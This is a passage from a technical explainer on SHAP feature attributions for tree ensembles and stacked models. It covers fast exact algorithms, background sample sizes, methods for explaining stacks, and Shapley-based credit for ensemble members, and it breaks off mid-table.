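The largest test used KDD Cup 1999, a dataset of network connections for detecting intrusions. Nadel and Wettenstein trained an XGBoost model with 100 trees of depth 6 and explained 2,984,154 rows against 4,898,431 background rows, with 127 features:

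| Method | Time |
|---|---|
| shap, on an ordinary processor | 8 years (estimate) |
| shap, on a graphics processor | 3 months (estimate) |
| PLTreeShap | 44 minutes |
| WOODELF, on an ordinary processor | 162 seconds |
| WOODELF, on a graphics processor | 16 seconds |

Nadel and Wettenstein estimated the times for shap by running it with 100 background rows and scaling up in proportion. This is reasonable, because they also tried 10, 20 and 50 rows and found that the time grew linearly. The comparison with PLTreeShap is less exact, because it doesn't support XGBoost and they had to run it on a LightGBM model with the same number of trees and maximum depth.

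Running shap for eight years is impractical, but even with only 100 background rows it took 90 minutes. WOODELF took less than three minutes with all 4.9 million. On another dataset, the two programs' attributions differed by at most 0.00001.

### Deep trees

WOODELF's preparation step becomes slow when the trees are deep. At each split, three of the four combinations of pass and fail can lead to the leaf, so a path that tests D different features has 3ᴰ such combinations. That is 729 for six features and about 14 million for 15. PLTreeShap has the same problem and must also repeat the work for each explained row.

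Wettenstein, Nadel and Boker (2026), in *WOODELF-HD*, replaced 3ᴰ with 2ᴰ, at the cost of an extra factor of D. They noticed that the case in which both rows pass a test doesn't need a separate calculation. Suppose both rows pass the age test in the example and sugar must still be absent. The attributions are then the sum of those for two simpler leaves:

| Leaf with the value 4 | Age gets | Sugar gets |
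|---|---|---|
| Age must be present, sugar absent | 2 | −2 |
| Age must be absent, sugar absent | −2 | −2 |
| Age can be either, sugar absent | 0 | −4 |

The last row matches the result for "pass both tests" in the earlier table. WOODELF-HD therefore prepares only the combinations in which exactly one of the two rows passes each test. It combines these with the pattern shares using a shortcut similar to Strassen's 1969 matrix multiplication method. It also merges repeated tests of the same feature and processes one leaf at a time, which saves memory.

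Wettenstein and colleagues compared the methods on a fraud-detection dataset, explaining 118,108 rows against 472,432 background rows. The models had 100 trees, and the computer had 50 GB of memory.

| Maximum depth | PLTreeShap | WOODELF | WOODELF-HD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 186 seconds | 12 seconds | 14 seconds |
| 9 | 39 minutes | 84 seconds | 47 seconds |
| 12 | 3.8 hours | 58 minutes | 104 seconds |
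| 15 | 12.8 hours (estimate) | 36 hours (estimate) | 285 seconds |
| 18 | Out of memory | Out of memory | 24 minutes |
| 21 | Out of memory | Out of memory | 3 hours |

The improvement makes no difference at XGBoost's default depth of 6, but many models are deeper. Wettenstein and colleagues cite a study of 38 datasets in which the best maximum depth for XGBoost was around 13. LightGBM doesn't limit depth by default.

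The computation WOODELF-HD requires still roughly doubles with each extra feature on a path, so it can't handle a random forest with 40 different features on some paths. The direct method can, because its computation per pair of rows depends only on the number of nodes, but it needs a small background dataset. No known algorithm avoids both the n × m comparisons and computation that grows exponentially with depth, and nobody has proved that such an algorithm is impossible.

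### How many background rows to use

SHAP's documentation for the tree explainer recommends 100 to 1,000 random background rows. RAPIDS, Nvidia's GPU libraries for data science, suggests starting with the same range for its version of the explainer.

SHAP may use fewer background rows than the user supplies. According to its documentation, the object that holds the background data keeps at most 100 rows by default and samples from larger datasets. In a GitHub discussion in May 2024, a user of the tree explainer complained that this happened whatever they tried. The library did not log a message when it took a sample until version 0.52.0, released in May 2026, according to its release notes. The message has the level "INFO", which Python normally hides.

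The limit is a setting called `max_samples`. One can create the background object separately with a higher limit, pass it to the explainer, and count the rows in the explainer's `data` attribute to confirm the change.

Attributions computed with a sample of 100 background rows can differ noticeably from those computed with the full dataset. In the earlier "A and B" example, A's attribution of 0.30 is an average over 100 background rows, and the standard deviation across those rows is 0.33. The typical error of an average is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of rows, so it is about 0.033 with 100 rows and 0.010 with 1,000. Halving the error takes four times as many rows.

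Zern and colleagues measured this error on three datasets by comparing attributions from samples with those from the full background data. They used R², which equals 1 for a perfect match, and averaged it over the features and ten repetitions:

| Dataset | R² with 100 rows | Lowest R² with 100 rows | R² with 1,000 rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| cpu_act | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.983 |
| house_16H | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.980 |
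| sulfur | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.998 |

On cpu_act, the squared error with 100 rows was about a fifth of the variance of the true attributions. These models had linear formulas in their leaves, so the numbers may differ for ordinary trees, but they show that a sample size adequate for one dataset can be poor for another.

Rare categories are a particular problem, because a category that covers 1% of the population is missing from about 37% of random samples of 100 rows. When it is missing, a yes/no feature for that category gets an attribution of zero for everyone outside the category, just as sex does for men in an all-male reference group.

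Explaining more predictions doesn't reduce the error from sampling the background data, because every explanation uses the same sample. If that sample contains too many older people, the attributions for age will be off for the whole dataset, often in the same direction. The library's additivity check can't detect this, because the attributions add up to the correct total for any background sample.

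The simplest way to measure the error is to repeat the calculation with new background samples. For example, one could draw ten random samples of 100 rows, explain the same 20 predictions with each, and calculate the standard deviation of each attribution across the ten runs. If income has an attribution of 0.40 and debt has 0.35, a standard deviation of 0.01 for each suggests that the difference is real, while 0.05 means another sample could easily reverse their order. Each sample needs a different random seed, because running the same code again may select the same 100 rows.

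With shallow trees, it is usually better to use all the available background rows with WOODELF or PLTreeShap, which removes the error from sampling the dataset. In Zern and colleagues' comparison, this even took less time than using 100 rows with the direct method. However, the dataset may itself be a small sample of the chosen reference population. A hospital with records for only 300 comparable patients will still have some uncertainty in its attributions after using all of them. It can estimate that uncertainty by drawing 300 rows with replacement many times and recomputing the attributions each time.

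## Explaining stacked models in terms of the input features

A stack's final output is a function of its base learners' predictions:

F(x) = g(f₁(x), …, fₖ(x))

Here f₁ to fₖ are the base learners and g is the meta-learner. Applying SHAP to g alone divides the output among the base learners' predictions. This can be enough when single inputs mean little. The stack in *Robust and Explainable Bicuspid Aortic Valve Diagnosis Using Stacked Ensembles on Echocardiography* (2026) diagnoses a heart-valve defect from ultrasound videos, where a SHAP value for each pixel isn't needed. Its SHAP values cover the meta-learner's ten inputs, which are two class probabilities from each of five neural networks. Separate heat maps show which parts of the images affected each network. A declined loan applicant, however, needs to know how income and debts affected the decision, rather than which of the bank's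 models had the most influence.

Three methods give attributions for the input features:

| Method | Meta-learner | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of the base learners' attributions | Linear | Exact if the base learners' attributions are exact |
| Sampling the whole pipeline | Any | Correct on average, but slow and noisy |
| Generalised rescale rule | Any with its own attribution method | Fast, but biased |

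The weighted sum is the best choice whenever the meta-learner is linear. For other meta-learners, sampling is safer than the rescale rule, which is mainly useful when sampling would take too long or when nobody can run the whole pipeline.

### Linear meta-learners

If the meta-learner is a weighted sum with weights w₁ to wₖ, linearity gives the attribution for feature i directly:

φᵢ(F) = w₁φᵢ(f₁) + … + wₖφᵢ(fₖ)

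Suppose a stack weights a boosted model by 0.7 and a random forest by 0.3. If income has an attribution of 0.20 in the boosted model and 0.10 in the random forest, its attribution in the stack is 0.14 + 0.03 = 0.17. A constant term in the meta-learner does not change the attributions, because it is the same for every coalition.

Many stacks meet this condition. The default meta-learner in R's SuperLearner package chooses non-negative weights that sum to 1, according to *Super Learner* (2026). SuperSurv, an R package for predicting survival times, explicitly relies on linearity. SuperSurv's *Interpreting the Black Box with SHAP & survex* describes how the package computes SHAP values for each active base learner and combines them using the meta-learner's weights.

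The SHAP explanations of the base learners must all use the same value function and the same background data. If an analyst explains the trees with path-dependent SHAP and a neural network with background SHAP, the weighted attributions still add up to a plausible total, but the meaning of "absent" differs between base learners. Using different samples of background rows for two base learners causes the same problem.

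The base learners' attributions must also be on the scale that the meta-learner receives. This is easy to miss with logistic regression, scikit-learn's default meta-learner for classification, because it normally receives probabilities and computes the stack's log-odds as a weighted sum of them. Explaining the stack's log-odds therefore requires attributions for the base learners' probabilities.

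For the earlier boosted classifier with two trees, the attributions were 3 for A and 1 for B in log-odds, but 0.612 and 0.150 in probability. If a logistic meta-learner gives the classifier's probability a weight of 4, the classifier contributes 2.45 to A's attribution and 0.60 to B's. Using the log-odds attributions by mistake would give 12 and 4.

Exact probability attributions are hard to compute for large boosted models. One solution is to give the meta-learner log-odds instead of probabilities. In scikit-learn, setting `stack_method` to `decision_function` does this for base learners that support it, including the library's own boosted classifiers. The change requires retraining the meta-learner and may affect accuracy. SuperSurv has a similar issue with base learners that return only a risk score. It converts these scores to survival probabilities before combining them, so the attributions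 have to describe the converted scores.

If the software refits the base learners on all the data after cross-validation, as scikit-learn's *StackingClassifier* does, the refitted models are the ones to explain, because the copies fitted during cross-validation aren't used for new predictions.

Nonlinear meta-learners make explanation harder, but they can predict better. In an appendix to their work on series of models, Chen and colleagues combined five neural networks that predicted deaths among participants in a US health survey. Averaging the five predictions worked better than any single network, combining them with logistic regression worked better than averaging, and combining them with boosted trees worked best.

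### Sampling the whole pipeline

A stack is a function from a row of features to a number, so any explainer that only needs to run the model can explain it. The user wraps the base learners, the meta-learner and any steps between them in a single function. The explainer samples orders of the features at random and averages each feature's contribution to the stack's output. As the number of orders and background rows grows, the averages converge to background SHAP for the whole stack.

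*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (Pratama and Tseng, 2026) applies this method to a stacked model of loan defaults. The stack has five base learners (two XGBoost models, a LightGBM model, a CatBoost model and a neural network) and a small neural network as the meta-learner. Pratama and Tseng explained the model's predictions for 100 applicants, using 200 background rows.

These explanations require a lot of computation. The data has 17 columns, so going through them in one order against all 200 background rows takes about 3,600 runs of the pipeline per applicant. Each base learner's prediction is an average over five versions trained on different parts of the data, so every run uses 25 base models. Explaining 100 applicants with one order each therefore takes about nine million base-model predictions. That is feasible, but slow for a bank that wants to explain every decision.

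Sampling more orders reduces the noise, but the sampling method also matters. *ShapleyOG* (2026) compares several estimators given the same limit on model evaluations. On a language task with 14 features, doubling the limit from 4,096 to 8,192 reduced one estimator's error from 0.00023 to 0.000041. On a crime dataset with 101 features, two estimators with the same limit of 4,096 had errors of 0.00014 and 0.05. Someone explaining a stack with many features may therefore gain more from a better estimator than from a longer run.

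One can run the pipeline for every coalition instead of sampling if there are only a few features. If there are more, one can repeat the calculation with different random seeds to see how much of each attribution is sampling noise.

### The generalised rescale rule

The rescale rule comes from DeepLIFT, a 2017 method that passes credit backwards through the layers of a neural network. Lundberg and Lee adapted it as DeepSHAP, which originally used one average case as the baseline. *Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition* (2025) describes the version in the shap library, which compares the prediction with many reference rows and averages the results. Chen and colleagues generalised the rule so that each step can be a linear model, a neural network or an ensemble of trees.

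For an explained row x and one background row b, the rule first divides the change in the stack's output among the base learners. Call base learner j's share ψⱼ. It then divides each share among the features, in proportion to their attributions in that base learner:

φᵢ(x, b) = Σⱼ φᵢ(fⱼ; x, b) × ψⱼ / ( fⱼ(x) − fⱼ(b) )

The fraction is the base learner's credit per unit of change in its prediction. If the prediction doesn't change, the rule sets the fraction to 0. In a longer series of models, the same step applies at each layer.

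Suppose a stack has two base learners, with these results for one background row:

| | Base learner 1 | Base learner 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in its prediction | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Income's attribution | 0.30 | −0.10 |
| Debt's attribution | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Credit from the meta-learner | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Credit per unit of change | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Income gets 0.30 × 0.5 − 0.10 × 0.2 = 0.13, and debt gets 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.20 × 0.2 = 0.09. These sum to 0.22, the total credit assigned to the two base learners when explaining the meta-learner. The totals always match if the attributions at each step satisfy efficiency, because each base learner's credit is then fully divided among the input features.

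The credit per unit of change differs between background rows, so the calculation has to finish for each row before the results are averaged. Suppose a single base learner outputs u = x₁ + x₂ and the meta-learner outputs u². For the explained row (1,1), u is 2 and the final output is 4. The two background rows, (0,1) and (1,2), have final outputs of 1 and 9.

The explained row differs from the first background row only in x₁, so x₁ gets the whole change in output, 4 − 1 = 3. It differs from the second only in x₂, so x₂ gets 4 − 9 = −5. Averaging over the two rows gives the exact attributions, 1.5 for x₁ and −2.5 for x₂. But if we averaged u over the background first, we would get 2, the same as its value for the explained row. The rule would then treat the base learner as unchanged and give both features 0, although the stack's output is 1 below the background average.

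H2O, an open-source machine-learning platform, has offered the rule for its own stacked ensembles since version 3.44. Anyone applying the rule by hand to H2O models needs separate attributions for each background row, which H2O's *Predict feature contributions* lists as an option. Explaining 1,000 rows against 1,000 background rows this way produces a million sets of attributions.

### Where the rule goes wrong

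The rule treats the base learners' predictions as inputs that can change independently. In a stack, they usually depend on the same features, so the rule can give the wrong answer even in very small models.

Suppose one base learner outputs x₁x₂, the other outputs x₁, and the meta-learner multiplies the two. The explained row is (1,1) and the baseline is (0,0).

| Present features | x₁x₂ | x₁ | Stack's output |
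|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ only | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| x₂ only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The output is 1 only if both features are present, so the exact attributions are 0.5 each. The rule instead starts with the meta-learner, which outputs 1 only if both base learners do, so each base learner gets 0.5. The rule then splits the first base learner's 0.5 equally between x₁ and x₂ and assigns all of the second's to x₁. The totals are 0.75 for x₁ and 0.25 for x₂.

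The error arises because the meta-learner's equal division of credit relies on an impossible case, in which x₁x₂ is 1 while x₁ is 0. A single model that computed x₁x₂ directly would make the same predictions on these rows, but each feature would receive an attribution of 0.5. The rule's attributions therefore depend on how the function is divided into models, much as path-dependent SHAP depends on the order of the splits in a tree.

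In another example, the only base learner outputs u = x₁ − x₂, and the meta-learner outputs max(u, 0). The explained row and the baseline are the same as before. The stack outputs 1 if only x₁ is present and 0 for every other coalition. Adding x₁ raises the output by 1 if x₁ comes first and doesn't change it if x₁ comes second, so the exact attribution for x₁ is 0.5. The exact attribution for x₂ is −0.5. But u is 0 for both the explained row and the baseline, so the rule gives both features 0.

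The rule would still give 0 and 0 if the meta-learner returned u unchanged, although the exact attributions would be 1 and −1, so the max function isn't the main reason for the error. Chen and colleagues state that the rule is exact when every model in the series is linear, but that holds only if the intermediate predictions change. This is a good reason to use the weighted sum for a linear meta-learner, even in software that offers the rule.

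DeepLIFT's other rule, RevealCancel, handles this example correctly. Chen and colleagues describe the rescale rule as treating all the features as one group, while RevealCancel calculates Shapley values for two groups, the features that raise u and those that lower it. Here each group has one feature, so the results are 0.5 and −0.5. However, RevealCancel was designed for a nonlinear function applied to a linear one, and most base learners aren't linear. Using more groups would reduce the error further, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of groups.

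Errors can be even larger if the meta-learner uses trees and a base learner's prediction barely changes. Suppose the prediction rises from 0.499 to 0.501, with attributions of +0.100 for income and −0.098 for debt. This crosses a split at 0.5 in the meta-learner, whose output rises by 0.2. The credit per unit of change is 0.2/0.002 = 100, so income gets +10 and debt gets −9.8. If the base learner simply adds the two effects, the exact attributions are 0.2 for income and 0 for debt, because income alone is enough to cross the split and debt never changes the result.

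Averaging over 100 background rows would reduce the effect of one such row to about 0.1 for each feature, but that could still be larger than many genuine attributions. Checking the totals can't reveal these errors, because the rule's attributions always add up correctly. A better test is to also explain a few dozen predictions by sampling, with enough runs to make the noise small, and compare the results.

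### Credit scores from separate companies

Sampling requires running the entire stack, which may be impossible if several companies own parts of it. For example, a bank's model might use a credit score from one company and a fraud score from another. The bank can use SHAP to learn that the credit score lowered an applicant's chances, but not which facts about the applicant lowered the score.

Chen and colleagues simulated this with data on home equity loan applications, where the task was to predict repayment. They gave three features to a boosted "fraud" model and nine to a neural network that stood in for a credit score. The bank's model, another boosted ensemble, received the two scores and the ten remaining features. Both outside models, including the "fraud" model, predicted repayment.

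The rescale rule lets the companies produce a joint explanation without sharing their models:

1. The companies agree on a set of background applicants.
2. The bank calculates attributions for its own features and the two scores, separately for each background applicant.
3. The bank sends each company the credit for its score.
4. Each company divides that credit among its own features and returns the result.

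Chen and colleagues explained the predictions for 1,000 applicants, using 100 background applicants. They compared the rule with KernelSHAP and IME, which estimate Shapley values by sampling, and with LIME, which fits a simple linear model around each prediction. The rule was several orders of magnitude faster than KernelSHAP and IME and about ten times as fast as LIME.

To test the attributions, they replaced the five features with the highest positive attributions with average values and measured how far the prediction fell. They then did the equivalent for negative attributions. The rule performed about as well as the best sampling methods and much better than LIME. This is encouraging, but the test mainly checks whether a method finds the right features to replace, so attributions of 0.75 and 0.25 could pass it even if the correct values were 0.5 and 0.5.

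The joint explanation also revealed features behind the scores. The fraud score depended heavily on the age of the applicant's oldest credit account, and the credit score on the number of months since the last missed payment. Oddly, a low number counted in the applicant's favour. The dataset uses negative codes for special cases, including applicants who have never missed a payment, which may explain this.

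Chen and colleagues argue that sampling methods don't work in this setting because these methods need access to every model. This may be too strong, since sampling needs only the models' outputs. For each pair of applicant and background applicant, the fraud company could send the bank its scores for all 8 combinations of its three features, and the credit company could send its scores for all 512 combinations of its nine. The bank could then sample as many feature orders as it liked without seeing either model. This would avoid the rule's bias, but the companies might refuse because it would reveal more about their models than attributions do.

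The rule also performed well on a mixed series of models, in which a neural network extracted features from images of handwritten digits and boosted trees used them to identify the zeros. It was about ten times as fast as the sampling methods. When Chen and colleagues replaced the top tenth of pixels, it did better than KernelSHAP and LIME and about as well as IME.

They acknowledge that the rule is biased and doesn't guarantee the properties that exact Shapley values have. They suggest using it for debugging or for finding scientific leads to study further. For high-stakes decisions, they say it may be better to run a method with those guarantees to completion, or to use a model that people can interpret directly. Lending is a high-stakes decision, so their own example supports using the rule only when those options are unavailable.

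Most recent evidence on DeepLIFT's rescale rule comes from neural networks rather than stacks. *Playing the network backward* (2026) tests the rule on eight measures of explanation quality. The rule scored better than one version of Integrated Gradients, another widely used method, on six measures and worse on two. It scored worse on seven measures than a version of SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. These results don't show how closely the rule matches exact Shapley values in a stack with trees.

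### Common errors

The simplest mistake is to explain one base learner and present the result as an explanation of the stack. SuperSurv's *Explain Predictions with Global SHAP (Kernel SHAP)* describes an option, `only_best`, that explains only the base learner with the highest weight. This saves time, but if that weight is 0.4, the explanation leaves out models with 60% of the weight.

Pratama and Tseng rejected this shortcut because a single base learner isn't the model that makes the decision. Their results suggest that it would still have found most of the main features. On average, two base learners shared 8.6 of their ten most important features, and all five had the loan's grade and its size relative to income in their top three. They disagreed more about less important features. For example, the importance of one loan purpose, starting a business, had a standard deviation across the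 five models equal to 83% of its mean. These figures are based on importances averaged over many applicants, and the base learners may disagree more about any one applicant.

Another mistake is to weight the base learners by their accuracy. The meta-learner's weights depend on how the models complement each other, so an accurate model can get a low weight if it adds little to the rest. Suppose two base learners are equally accurate, but the meta-learner gives them weights of 0.9 and 0.1:

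| | Income | Debt |
|---|---|---|
| Base learner 1 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Base learner 2 | −0.10 | 0.30 |
| Stack, using the meta-learner's weights | 0.26 | 0.12 |
| Average weighted by accuracy | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Weighting by accuracy makes debt look twice as important as income, when income actually contributed more than twice as much as debt.

The R package shapley, which works with models built in H2O, deliberately weights models by performance. *Weighted Mean SHAP and CI for Robust Feature Assessment in ML Grid* explains that the package converts each model's absolute SHAP values into shares of the total, then averages the shares using weights such as R² or the area under the ROC curve. This is a reasonable way to find features that matter across many good models. The package also offers this for stacked ensembles, but there the method doesn't explain the stack's predictions, because taking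 absolute values removes the signs. If one base learner raises the output because of income and another lowers it by the same amount, income looks important even though its effect on the stack is zero.

Features that go directly to the meta-learner are also easy to forget. In scikit-learn, setting `passthrough` to true gives the meta-learner the original features as well as the base learners' predictions, according to the *StackingClassifier* documentation for a TypeScript version of the library. A feature can then affect the output directly, through the base learners, or both.

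Suppose a linear meta-learner multiplies a base learner's predicted default risk by 0.5 and subtracts 0.002 for every $1,000 of income. An applicant earns $20,000 more than the background average, and income has an attribution of −0.04 in the base learner. Income lowers the output by 0.02 through the base learner and by another 0.04 directly, so its total attribution is −0.06. Combining only the base learners' attributions would omit the direct effect, which is two-thirds of the total. To include it, the rescale rule treats the direct input as a base learner that returns the feature unchanged, so the feature receives the full attribution the meta-learner gives that input.

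These mistakes usually give the attributions the wrong sum, unlike the rescale rule's errors. The sum should equal the stack's output minus its average output over the background data, on the scale that the meta-learner's weights apply to. Comparing the sum with a single base learner's output would miss the problem.

### Using attributions as inputs

*XStacking* (Garouani, Barhrhouj and Teste, 2025) computes SHAP values before the meta-learner makes its prediction, whereas they are usually computed afterwards. It trains the base learners as usual, calculates each one's attributions for every row, and gives the meta-learner those attributions instead of the predictions. With three base learners and ten features, the meta-learner receives 30 inputs rather than three. Leaving out the predictions loses little information, because each base learner's attributions add up to its prediction minus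 a constant.

Garouani and colleagues compared XStacking with ordinary stacking on 29 datasets. The base learners were decision trees, linear models and neural networks, and the meta-learner was either a support vector machine (SVM) or XGBoost. XStacking was at least as accurate as ordinary stacking on 16 of the 17 classification datasets with the SVM, and on 14 with XGBoost. With the SVM, it did better on 11 of the 12 regression datasets. The error on one of them, cpu_small, fell from 22.4 to 11.3.

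These gains may come partly from giving the meta-learner more information, since 30 attributions describe a row in much more detail than three predictions do. A fairer comparison would be with a stack that also passes the original features to the meta-learner.

Garouani and colleagues call the result inherently explainable because the meta-learner's inputs are attributions, but those attributions explain the base learners. The meta-learner can combine them in any way that improves accuracy, and an SVM or a set of boosted trees with 30 attributions as inputs is no easier to interpret than one with 30 ordinary features. Even if income has a large positive attribution in every base learner, those attributions could lower the meta-learner's prediction.

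Applying SHAP to a meta-learner that takes SHAP values as inputs doesn't fully explain the stacked model in terms of the original features, because one feature's attribution can depend on other features. For example, if a base learner outputs x₁x₂ and the baseline is (0,0), the attribution for x₁ is x₁x₂/2. If the meta-learner simply returns that number, its output for the row (1,1) is 0.5, and its own SHAP values assign all of it to the input labelled x₁. But the final output is zero unless both features are present, so each should get 0.25. Calculating the correct values requires sampling the whole pipeline, which is especially slow for XStacking because every run has to calculate new SHAP values for all the base learners.

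## Dividing credit among the base learners

People who maintain an ensemble often want to know which of its base learners matter. They may mean how much each one moved a particular prediction, or how much each one contributes to the ensemble's accuracy. Calculating the contribution to accuracy requires the true outcomes. But a base learner that raises an applicant's estimated risk by ten points has a large effect on the prediction whether or not the applicant later defaults.

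### Credit for one prediction

Applying SHAP to the meta-learner alone, with the base learners' predictions as its features, shows how much each base learner in a stack moved a prediction. The rescale rule starts with the same calculation, then passes the credit on to the input features. If the meta-learner is a weighted sum, a base learner's credit is its weight times the difference between its prediction and its average prediction over the background data. The same formula works for a forest of k trees, where each tree has a weight of 1/k.

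These credits are hard to interpret when two base learners are nearly identical. Suppose both predict a risk of 0.30 for an applicant, against an average of 0.10. Three stacks with different weights would divide the credit like this:

| Weights | Base learner 1 gets | Base learner 2 gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 0.8 and 0 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 1.8 and −1 | 0.36 | −0.20 |

If the two base learners always agree, the three stacks make identical predictions, so the choice of weights depends on training details such as the penalty on large weights. If the base learners differ slightly, noise in the training data can determine the weights, and retraining might move most of the credit from one base learner to the other. The total is 0.16 in every row, so the pair's combined credit is more reliable than either number alone. Conditional SHAP would give each base learner 0.08 in all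 three stacks, even the one where base learner 2 has zero weight.

The heart-valve stack in *Robust and Explainable Bicuspid Aortic Valve Diagnosis Using Stacked Ensembles on Echocardiography* has an exact version of this problem, because each network outputs two probabilities that sum to 1, so either one determines the other. SHAP with background data can also combine a probability of 0.9 for one class from the patient's scan with 0.6 for the other class from another patient's scan. No network could output this pair, since it sums to 1.5. Treating each network's two probabilities as a single player avoids both problems.

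Chen and colleagues calculated this kind of credit for their five neural networks that predict mortality. When the meta-learner was a simple average, the networks had equal weights, but their credits still differed because their predictions did. Logistic regression relied mainly on the two most accurate networks. With boosted trees, a high prediction from one of those two lowered the stack's output. The five networks had the same design and task, so the trees were probably using differences between them, much like the weights of 1.8 and −1 above, and the lower output doesn't mean that the network was wrong.

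### A vote among three classifiers

To measure each model's contribution to accuracy, one can define a game whose players are the models. The value of a coalition is the accuracy of an ensemble containing only those models.

Suppose three classifiers vote on a case and the ensemble is right if it gets at least two correct votes. If all three are correct, removing any one leaves two correct votes, so the ensemble is still right. Leave-one-out, which scores a model by the effect of removing it from the full ensemble, therefore gives each classifier 0. The Shapley calculation adds the classifiers in a random order, and the second one added makes the ensemble right. Each classifier is second in a third of the orders, so each gets ⅓.

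Now suppose classifier C is wrong. The vote succeeds once both A and B have joined, and each joins after the other in half of the orders.

| Votes | Leave-one-out: A, B, C | Shapley value: A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| All three correct | 0, 0, 0 | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ |
| C wrong | 1, 1, 0 | ½, ½, 0 |

The ensemble is right in both cases, but the leave-one-out scores add up to 0 in the first and 2 in the second. The Shapley values add up to 1 each time. Because Shapley values are linear, averaging a model's values over many cases gives its share of the ensemble's accuracy.

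### Ensemble games

*The Shapley Value of Classifiers in Ensemble Games* (Rozemberczki and Sarkar, 2021) extends this vote to classifiers that output probabilities. Each model contributes the probability it gives to the true class, divided by the number of models in the full ensemble. A coalition wins if the sum of its members' contributions reaches a cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.5 and probabilities of only 0 or 1, this game is the same as the three-classifier vote.

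The credit doesn't have to be proportional to the probabilities. Suppose three models give the true class 0.90, 0.80 and 0.65. With a cutoff of 0.5, a coalition's probabilities must add up to at least 1.5 to win. The first model reaches that total with either of the others, but the second and third together reach only 1.45. The Shapley values are therefore ⅔, ⅙ and ⅙, so the second and third models get equal credit despite their different probabilities.

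If the full ensemble gets a case wrong, Rozemberczki and Sarkar switch to a "dual" game, in which a coalition wins by misclassifying the case. A model with a high value in that game bears much of the responsibility for the error.

The Troupe algorithm approximates the Shapley values without listing the possible coalitions. A model's Shapley value is the probability that adding it takes the coalition over the cutoff. For each coalition size, Troupe uses a normal distribution to estimate how often the other models fall short of the cutoff by no more than the new model would add. It then combines the estimates for all sizes. The running time per case grows with the square of the number of models.

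Rozemberczki and Sarkar tested Troupe on three datasets of 1,000 graphs each, taken from Reddit, Twitch and GitHub. The ensemble had nine logistic regressions, each using a different numerical summary of the graphs. Troupe's error, compared with exact values, was below 5% in 26 of the 27 combinations of dataset and model, with a median of 1.5%. Sampling 1,000 random orders had a median error of 3.4%. But nine models have only 512 coalitions, so an approximation is unnecessary here. The theoretical guarantee for larger ensembles is weak. With 50 models, it allows an error of up to 0.23 on a single case, while the average Shapley value is at most 0.02.

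They also used the values to prune a random forest of 50 trees, keeping the trees with the highest values. The pruned forests beat those produced by other pruning methods on two of the three datasets. In another test, they mixed random noise into the outputs of half the trees in a forest of 20, and even a little noise clearly lowered those trees' values. A third test used 1,000 neural networks of different sizes. The larger networks had higher values in both the original and the dual game, so they contributed more to both the ensemble's successes and its errors. A high value in the original game alone therefore does not prove that a model is good.

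### Exact values for plurality votes

Sarpe, Georgakopoulos and Gionis (2026) introduced an exact method in *Exact power indices for plurality-voting ensembles*. In their game, each coalition votes separately and the most popular class wins, with no fixed cutoff and ties broken at random. A coalition gets 1 if the correct class wins outright, a half if that class ties with one other, and 0 if that class loses or the coalition is empty.

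The difference matters for pruning. If an ensemble of 50 needs 26 correct votes, a classifier can change the result only by joining a coalition with exactly 25 correct votes, so its Shapley value doesn't show how it would perform in an ensemble of ten.

In the example with three correct classifiers, the new game still gives each ⅓. If C is wrong, A and B get 7/12 each and C gets −1/6, because adding C to A or B alone turns a win into a tie. A wrong vote can therefore lower a coalition's value in this game, whereas in the game with a cutoff it adds nothing.

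The method, called ENPOWER, is fast because classifiers that cast the same vote on a case are interchangeable and must have the same Shapley value. If 30 of 50 classifiers are right about a yes/no question, there are only two values to compute, one for the 30 and one for the 20. Apart from joining first, a correct classifier changes the result only by breaking a tie or creating one. For A in the example, the calculation is:

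- A joins first in ⅓ of orders and adds 1.
- A joins after both B and C in ⅓ of orders, breaks their tie and adds ½.
- A joins after C alone in ⅙ of orders, creates a tie and adds ½.

The total is ⅓ + ⅙ + 1/12 = 7/12. For larger ensembles, ENPOWER uses a formula to count the coalitions of each kind instead of listing them, so its running time grows only in proportion to the number of classifiers and the number of cases.

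With more than two classes, wrong votes can split among several labels. In that case, ENPOWER counts coalitions using polynomials, somewhat as TreeSHAP keeps totals by coalition size. The time needed to compute Shapley values grows with the cube of the number of classifiers, and it was high for an ensemble of 150 on the largest dataset.

The shortcut requires unweighted votes, because two classifiers with the same vote but different weights are not interchangeable. One of the test ensembles was AdaBoost, a boosting method that normally weights its models' votes, so its values describe an unweighted version of it. ENPOWER also can't use probabilities.

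Sarpe and colleagues tested ENPOWER on six datasets with a random forest of 50 trees, an AdaBoost ensemble of 150 models and a mixed ensemble of 30. For two-class problems, ENPOWER took less than a second even on the largest datasets, while sampling methods took up to hundreds or thousands of seconds. Smaller ensembles chosen by its rankings were often among the most accurate. But on one dataset, with the AdaBoost ensemble, ranking the models by their individual accuracy worked as well as ENPOWER's ranking at every ensemble size.

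They also applied it to CLIP, a model that matches images with text, treating 22 wordings of the text as voters. On three image datasets, the wordings that ENPOWER selected were more accurate than those selected by two approximations for the game with a cutoff, and at least as accurate as those selected by individual accuracy. The best selections used at most 17 of the 22 wordings. Every wording cast a hard vote in this experiment, whereas CLIP's developers combined soft votes, so the results don't show whether the selections would improve CLIP as people normally use it.

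### Forecasting ensembles

In *Beyond forecast leaderboards*, Kim, Ray and Reich (2024) measured the contributions of individual models to an ensemble that forecast COVID-19 deaths in the United States. The ensemble was an equally weighted average of the models' forecasts. Kim and colleagues scored each model by leave-one-out and by its Shapley-weighted average contribution to all sub-ensembles.

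The empty ensemble has no score because it makes no forecast. Kim and colleagues therefore dropped it and rescaled the remaining weights, so a model gets no credit for joining first. They acknowledge that the results only approximate Shapley values. With n models, the credits add up to n/(n − 1) times the ensemble's improvement over the average single model, rather than to the ensemble's whole score.

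They chose ten models that submitted more than 90% of the possible forecasts for 50 states over 109 weeks, and gave any missing forecast the worst score for that task. Some of the results follow, with error measured by the weighted interval score, which penalises forecasts for wide ranges and for missing the outcome.

| Model | Error | Credit over all sub-ensembles | Leave-one-out |
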